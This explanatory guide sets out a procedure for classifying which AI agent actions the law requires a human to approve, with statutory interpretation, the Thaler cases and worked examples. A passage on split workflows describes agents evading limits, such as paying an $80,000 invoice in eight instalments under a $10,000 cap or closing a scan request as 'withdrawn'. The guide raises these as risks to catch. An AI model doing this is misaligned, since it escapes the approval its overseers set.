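A company that uses agents for several kinds of work can classify each action by asking the same questions in the same order. The answer is one of four results:

- Human commitment always required: a person must take or approve the committing step, whatever the outcome.
- Human commitment required for some outcomes: the agent may commit certain outcomes alone, usually the favourable ones, but a person must commit the others.
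- Autonomy under supervision: the agent may commit every outcome, but the law requires people to watch the system, keep controls over it, or review its decisions on request.
- No human requirement: the law requires neither, though the company still answers for any harm.

The first three are regulated autonomy and the last is unregulated.

### The procedure

1. Name the action by its legal effect and find its point of commitment. "Handling a refill" is too vague. If a doctor prescribed tablets with three refills and one is left, the agent is only requesting tablets that the doctor has already authorised. If none is left, the agent is renewing the prescription, which takes a new authorisation, and the commitment comes when the renewal goes to the pharmacy.
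2. Fix the jurisdiction and the party the agent acts for. In a US federal court, for example, people may file their own briefs without a lawyer, but a corporation generally may not.
3. Ask whether the law reserves the act to the holder of a licence or office. If it does, a person must always commit the act.
4. Ask whether a named person must vouch for the content. If so, the result is again "always required".
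5. Ask whether the act refuses, reduces or withdraws something that an individual sought or had. If a person must make such decisions, the result is "required for some outcomes". If the individual only has a right to human review afterwards, it is "autonomy under supervision".
6. Ask whether the law requires a separate human approver. If it does, a person must commit every transaction that the rule covers.
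7. Ask whether a staffing rule applies. The result is then usually "autonomy under supervision", because someone must be on duty but need not approve what the machine does.
8. If every answer so far is no, ask whether a binding duty to supervise the system applies. Official advice doesn't count. US cybersecurity agencies urge companies to put agents under human oversight, as Baker McKenzie notes, but their guidance is not a legal duty.
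9. Check effective dates, waivers and pre-emption, which is the overriding of state law by federal law. Any of these can change an earlier answer.

Several rules can apply to one act, and the strictest result governs, so all of questions 3 to 7 are worth asking even after a yes to one of them.

### Reading the decisive words

The answers often depend on a single word in a statute.

| Word | Usual meaning | What follows for an agent | Where it can mislead |
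|---|---|---|---|
| "Natural person" | A human being | Neither software nor a company qualifies | It may describe the person affected, as in the GDPR, and not the decision-maker |
| "Individual" | A human being, unless the statute indicates otherwise | Software can't fill the role | A ban on what "no individual" may do can miss software |
| "Person" | A human or an organisation such as a company | A company can often act through software | The context may narrow it to humans |
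| "Licensed" | Holding a licence granted under some other law | Software fails if that law licenses only people | A definition elsewhere may widen it |
| "Signed" | Someone has adopted the document as their own | There must be a signer, though software may apply the signature | It doesn't show whether the signer must have read the document |
| "Solely" | With nothing else contributing | A rule on "solely automated" decisions stops applying once a human takes a meaningful part | It has the opposite effect when it describes a person's role |

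The leading American case on AI and the word "individual" is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a patent case. In July 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to patent two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the Supreme Court had already held, in a 2012 case about a different statute, that the word means a human unless Congress indicated otherwise. Other parts of the Act supported this reading. An inventor must swear to a belief about "himself or herself", and the Act never adds "itself".

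Thaler pointed out that the Act elsewhere uses the wider word "whoever". Federal law defines both "whoever" and "person" to include companies and partnerships, unless the context indicates otherwise. The court agreed that a company can therefore infringe a patent, but found this irrelevant to who can be an inventor. A statute can thus use a narrower word for who may act than for who may be punished. If only an "individual" may certify a document but any "person" can be fined for a false one, a company could be fined for a certificate its agent had no power to give.

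Software isn't a "person" under the federal definition either. An agent can act under a rule about persons only as a tool of the human or company that uses it.

When a statute doesn't define a word, a court may have to infer its meaning from the rest of the statute. Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing another of his AI systems as its author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit examined how the Copyright Act treats authors elsewhere. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some of the author's rights pass to a surviving spouse and children, and a transfer of ownership needs a signature. The Act also consistently treats machines as tools. The court did not consider any one of these provisions decisive, since many human authors have no children, for example, but it concluded that together they make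 sense only if authors are human. The Copyright Office had also formally required a human author since 1973, three years before Congress passed the Act.

The same method works for other undefined words. Suppose a safety statute requires a "supervisor" but doesn't define the word. If, under other sections, the supervisor must pass a medical examination, must give evidence at inquiries and can be suspended for misconduct, the supervisor almost certainly has to be a human.

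The US Supreme Court declined to hear the copyright case on 2 March 2026, which left the ruling in place. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) explains that the Court could still consider the question in a later case. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion about inventors in 2023. South Africa, however, has granted patents that name DABUS. The Federal Circuit gave this no weight because the South African office was not interpreting the American statute.

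All these rulings concern who can obtain a right, so they are only a guide to statutes about safety or professional licences. They also don't stop a human from using AI to do the work. The D.C. Circuit explained that the author can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI, in a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. If a statute requires a human, the reader still has to work out how much the human must do, because adding a human name may not be enough. Under US Patent and Trademark Office guidance, as Baker McKenzie describes it, someone must have made a sufficient inventive contribution, and merely accepting an agent's output doesn't count.

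For "licensed", it helps to look first for a definition. U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the bill that would let AI prescribe, would keep the federal phrase "practitioner licensed by law" and add a paragraph under which the phrase "includes" certain AI. Anyone who read only the original phrase would miss the change. Even if the bill passed, today's chatbots would not qualify, because they would also need the FDA's permission, and an FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press in July 2026 that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot. The bill is also poor evidence that AI qualifies under existing law, because Congress hasn't passed it, even though its official title describes it as one to "clarify" that AI can qualify.

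When a law says "signed", the reader has to work out who the signer is and whether the signer must act in person. In the copyright case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit remarked that machines lack the "legal capacity to provide an authenticating signature". An agent can still bind its company to a contract under E-SIGN, because the law attributes the signature to the company. Whether a human has to sign in person usually depends on nearby words, such as "certify", "personal" or "sole control".

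"Solely" is the easiest of these words to misread. A law against refusals based "solely" on software is fairly weak, since it doesn't apply when a human contributes something meaningful to the decision. Texas's ban on automated insurance refusals uses the stricter phrase "wholly or partly". But "solely" makes the US pension rule on computer-generated advice stricter, because trades must take place "solely at the direction of" the worker, so no one else may direct them.

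### When the statute is silent

Many statutes that never mention AI still specify clearly who must act, as Arkansas's rule on prior authorisation does. So the first thing to check is whether the statute specifies who must act.

If it is, a private company can normally go ahead. But if an unapproved act would be unlawful or void even when the agent got everything right, the answer to one of the earlier questions needs rechecking.

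Public bodies differ because they need a legal power to act, and statutes often give that power to a particular official. In 2018 an Australian appeals court considered a tax office letter that appeared to waive part of the interest a taxpayer owed. An official had produced the letter from a computer template without deciding to waive anything. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, so the taxpayer could not rely on it.

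Some legislatures have dealt with this problem directly. Britain's Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. If the law has no such provision, a public body should get advice.

### Six actions, step by step

The table applies the procedure to six actions, two of them in two different places. The renewal is for amlodipine, a common blood-pressure drug, and the patient has no refills left. The scan is for a Californian whose health plan follows state law. The invoice is the packaging factory's $80,000 bill for a conveyor belt. A lawyer is filing the brief for a client in a US federal court.

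| Action | Licence? | Attestation? | Refusal rule? | Separate approver? | Staffing rule? | Duty to supervise? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing the drug in Doctronic's Utah trial | Yes, but the state has waived enforcement | A prescriber's name appears | No | No | No | Yes, under the trial's terms | Always required in phase one |
| Renewing the drug in a state without a waiver | Yes | Usually the prescriber's signature | No | No | No | Not reached | Always required |
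| Approving or refusing the scan | Only for refusal | No | Yes | No | No | Not reached | Required for some outcomes |
| Paying the invoice | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Autonomy under supervision |
| Filing the brief | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not reached | Always required |
| Rejecting a job applicant in London | No | No | Review on request | No | No | Not reached | Autonomy under supervision |
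| Rejecting a job applicant in Frankfurt | No | No | Yes, with exceptions | No | No | Not reached | Required for some outcomes |
| Ordering office supplies | No | No | No | No | No | No | No human requirement |

#### The renewal

The last step of the procedure matters most for the Utah renewal. The agreement that the Utah Department of Commerce published lists amlodipine, but the waiver covers only Doctronic, and only renewals it sends to Utah-licensed pharmacists for Utah residents. Doctronic's agent could not rely on the waiver to renew a prescription for a Nevada resident visiting Salt Lake City.

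The waiver's first 12 months have ended, since the last party signed the agreement on 24 October 2025. Anyone relying on the waiver now should first confirm that the state granted an extension, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the period ended. Without an extension, the Utah renewal is in the same position as a renewal in any state without a waiver.

The list of drugs the waiver covers also changes. According to the Associated Press, Utah has removed several, including one for irregular heartbeats. An agent still using the original list could renew a drug that is no longer covered.

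In phase one, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In later phases, the state's terms would let the AI act autonomously under supervision, but the federal rule on who may authorise a prescription would make the result uncertain. The agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

Outside Utah, a licensed prescriber has to authorise the renewal. But the Associated Press reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, so a company should check each state for a waiver.

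#### The scan, the invoice and the brief

The agent may approve the scan alone, but a clinician must make any refusal on medical grounds. Under an employer's self-insured plan, the classification would probably be autonomy under supervision, because the agent could refuse the scan on its own and a person would decide any appeal.

The law doesn't require a separate approver for the invoice, but the factory must keep adequate controls and follow its own approval procedure until management openly changes it. If a US federal agency were buying the same conveyor belt, human approval would be classified as "always required", because a certifying officer must certify the voucher.

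For the brief, the answer to two questions is yes, because only a licensed lawyer may represent the client and the lawyer must also sign. An agent may research and draft the brief, and possibly upload it once the lawyer has checked it.

#### The job applicant and the office supplies

Suppose a retailer with offices in London and Frankfurt receives 1,000 applications for a manager's job in each city. Its agent invites some applicants to an interview and rejects the rest. An invitation raises little legal difficulty in either city, because a manager will meet the applicant before anyone makes an offer.

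In London, the agent may usually reject applicants by itself, but the retailer must tell them about the automated decision and let them contest it with a human. If a CV mentions depression or a trade union post, the stricter rule on sensitive data applies, and a person should normally make the decision.

In Frankfurt, the retailer needs an exception to Article 22 before its agent may reject anyone. Consent is a doubtful basis because few applicants feel free to refuse it. European privacy regulators have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist. The argument is weaker for 1,000 applications, which two employees could review in about a week at five minutes per application. The retailer should therefore have a person decide each rejection. If the Frankfurt office has a works council, German law also requires the council's agreement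 to guidelines for selecting staff, even if AI draws them up. From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will also require the retailer to assign trained people to oversee the system.

For the office supplies, the answer at every step is no. Paying for them is a separate action, and at a listed company the payment is subject to the same duty that applies to the conveyor belt.

### Workflows split into small steps

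A company can split an action, on purpose or by accident, so that no single step looks like the action the law restricts. Suppose a health insurer in California uses three agents to handle a request for a knee scan. The first asks the doctor for a missing record of physiotherapy, the second sends a reminder a week later, and the third closes the file as "withdrawn" after 14 days. The patient doesn't get the scan, even though no agent refused it.

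You can catch this by applying the first step of the procedure to the whole chain, comparing what the patient wanted at the start with what the patient has at the end. The physiotherapy record helps to show whether the patient needs the scan, so closing the file because the record is missing is probably a refusal on medical grounds, and a clinician should make that decision. California also bars software from delaying care on those grounds, so the two-week wait could break the rule even if a clinician eventually looked at the file.

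Ranking applicants can also amount to rejecting them. Suppose the retailer's agent ranks the 1,000 Frankfurt applicants instead of rejecting any, and a manager reads only the top 20. The agent's ranking has then determined which 980 applicants lose their chance. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the ranking is probably an automated decision, because the manager relies on it so heavily. It would be much less likely to count as one if the manager read every application and treated the ranking as one piece of information.

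An agent can split payments in the same way. If the factory's agent may pay up to $10,000 at a time, it could pay the $80,000 bill in eight instalments. Each instalment is within the limit, but management never authorised an $80,000 purchase. The limit should apply to the total for each invoice or supplier.

Baum and Laux distinguish a person who is necessary for every output from one who is necessary only for the outputs they change. If a doctor monitors an insurer's agent and reverses 40 of its 10,000 refusals, the doctor has determined those 40 outcomes but only supervised the other 9,960. If a statute requires a clinician to make every refusal, those 9,960 refusals violate it.

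Most of these laws let an agent prepare an act that a person then performs, so dividing the work this way is often legitimate. It becomes a problem when the person controls only a small part of the act, as when a clerk may correct the wording of a letter refusing a scan but can't approve the scan.

### Standing instructions

A manager may argue that she approved an agent's actions in advance by telling it what to do. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory control if she can inspect the results and revise her instruction. They treat the instruction as part of the system's design if nobody can revisit it while the system is in use. In either case, the agent acts without waiting for her, so she is not in the loop for any particular action.

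Her instruction is enough if the law accepts a general authorisation. US securities law expressly accepts one for payments, so the factory's management can give its agent a standing rule for paying invoices. A standing order for printer paper needs no legal permission.

Prescriptions fall in between. A doctor can generally authorise a year's refills of amlodipine for one patient in a single prescription, and an agent may then request each refill as it falls due. But the doctor can't authorise refills for all patients by telling the agent to renew amlodipine for anyone whose blood pressure is below 140/90. The agent would then be deciding which patients should keep taking the drug, a decision the licensing law reserves for licensed professionals. Utah's draft bill would permit some decisions of this kind under an approved protocol.

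A standing instruction usually doesn't satisfy a law that requires attention to one person's circumstances. A medical director in California can't tell an agent to refuse every knee scan for patients who haven't had six weeks of physiotherapy, because the state requires a clinician to consider each patient's own history. A lawyer also can't tell an agent to sign any brief whose citations pass an automated check, because Rule 11 requires the lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry into each filing.

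The statute's wording often shows which kind of authorisation it accepts. "General authorization", "policy" and "protocol" suggest that standing instructions are enough, while "each", "individual circumstances" and "specific" suggest that a human must approve case by case.

A reasonable instruction can become a way of avoiding review over time. For example, four 90-day renewals in a row keep a patient on a drug for about a year. The plan in the Utah Department of Commerce agreement limits how many times patients can renew each drug before they must see a clinician, in person or by telehealth. Anyone who writes a standing instruction for repeated acts should consider a similar limit.

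### When the result is uncertain, and whom to ask

Sometimes the procedure can only return "uncertain", most often because no court has interpreted the decisive word. Nobody knows whether a prescriber's name is enough under federal law if the prescriber never saw the prescription, or whether a Texas insurer's agent may recommend a refusal. In other cases a fact is missing. A lender can't tell whether its employees or its agent make the decisions until it has measured how often the employees disagree with the agent, and why. Two legal authorities may also conflict, as they could if the federal government sued to block a state's insurance law.

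The company should note which question produced the doubt and, in the meantime, have a qualified person take the committing step. That is usually safe, because few laws forbid a human to decide. It doesn't help where the law bars software from the task altogether. A therapist in Illinois can't make what a chatbot says to a client lawful by approving it, and a physician in Texas who adopts an agent's recommendation may still have let software make part of the decision. In those cases the agent has to stay out of that step until somebody resolves the doubt.

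The best body to ask is normally the one that can enforce the rule or waive it:

- for a prescription, the state's licensing authority, and the FDA on whether the software is a medical device
- for an insurance refusal, the state insurance regulator, or the US Labor Department if the plan is an employer's own
- for a listed company's payments, its outside auditor first and then the SEC's staff
- for a court filing, the court's local rules and any standing order by the judge
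- for a job applicant, the ICO in London and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in Frankfurt

The question should describe the committing step exactly. "May our agent send a rejection that no employee has read?" might get a more useful answer than "May we use AI in hiring?", which will get a general one. Under the GDPR, a company must consult the regulator before it starts if its own impact assessment finds a high risk that it can't reduce. The regulator normally has eight weeks to give written advice.

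It also matters whom the answer binds. The Utah Medical Licensing Board only advises, so it could not end the Doctronic waiver. According to the Associated Press, a separate board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the trial. But the waiver binds only the licensing division, so injured patients and other parts of the state government can still sue. Similarly, a letter in which SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement doesn't stop a private lawsuit.

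If the classification is in doubt, a lawyer qualified in the relevant jurisdiction can estimate how a court would rule, and the company can decide whether to accept the risk. The company should reclassify the action if the agent gains a new power, starts serving people in another state or country, or loses a waiver.
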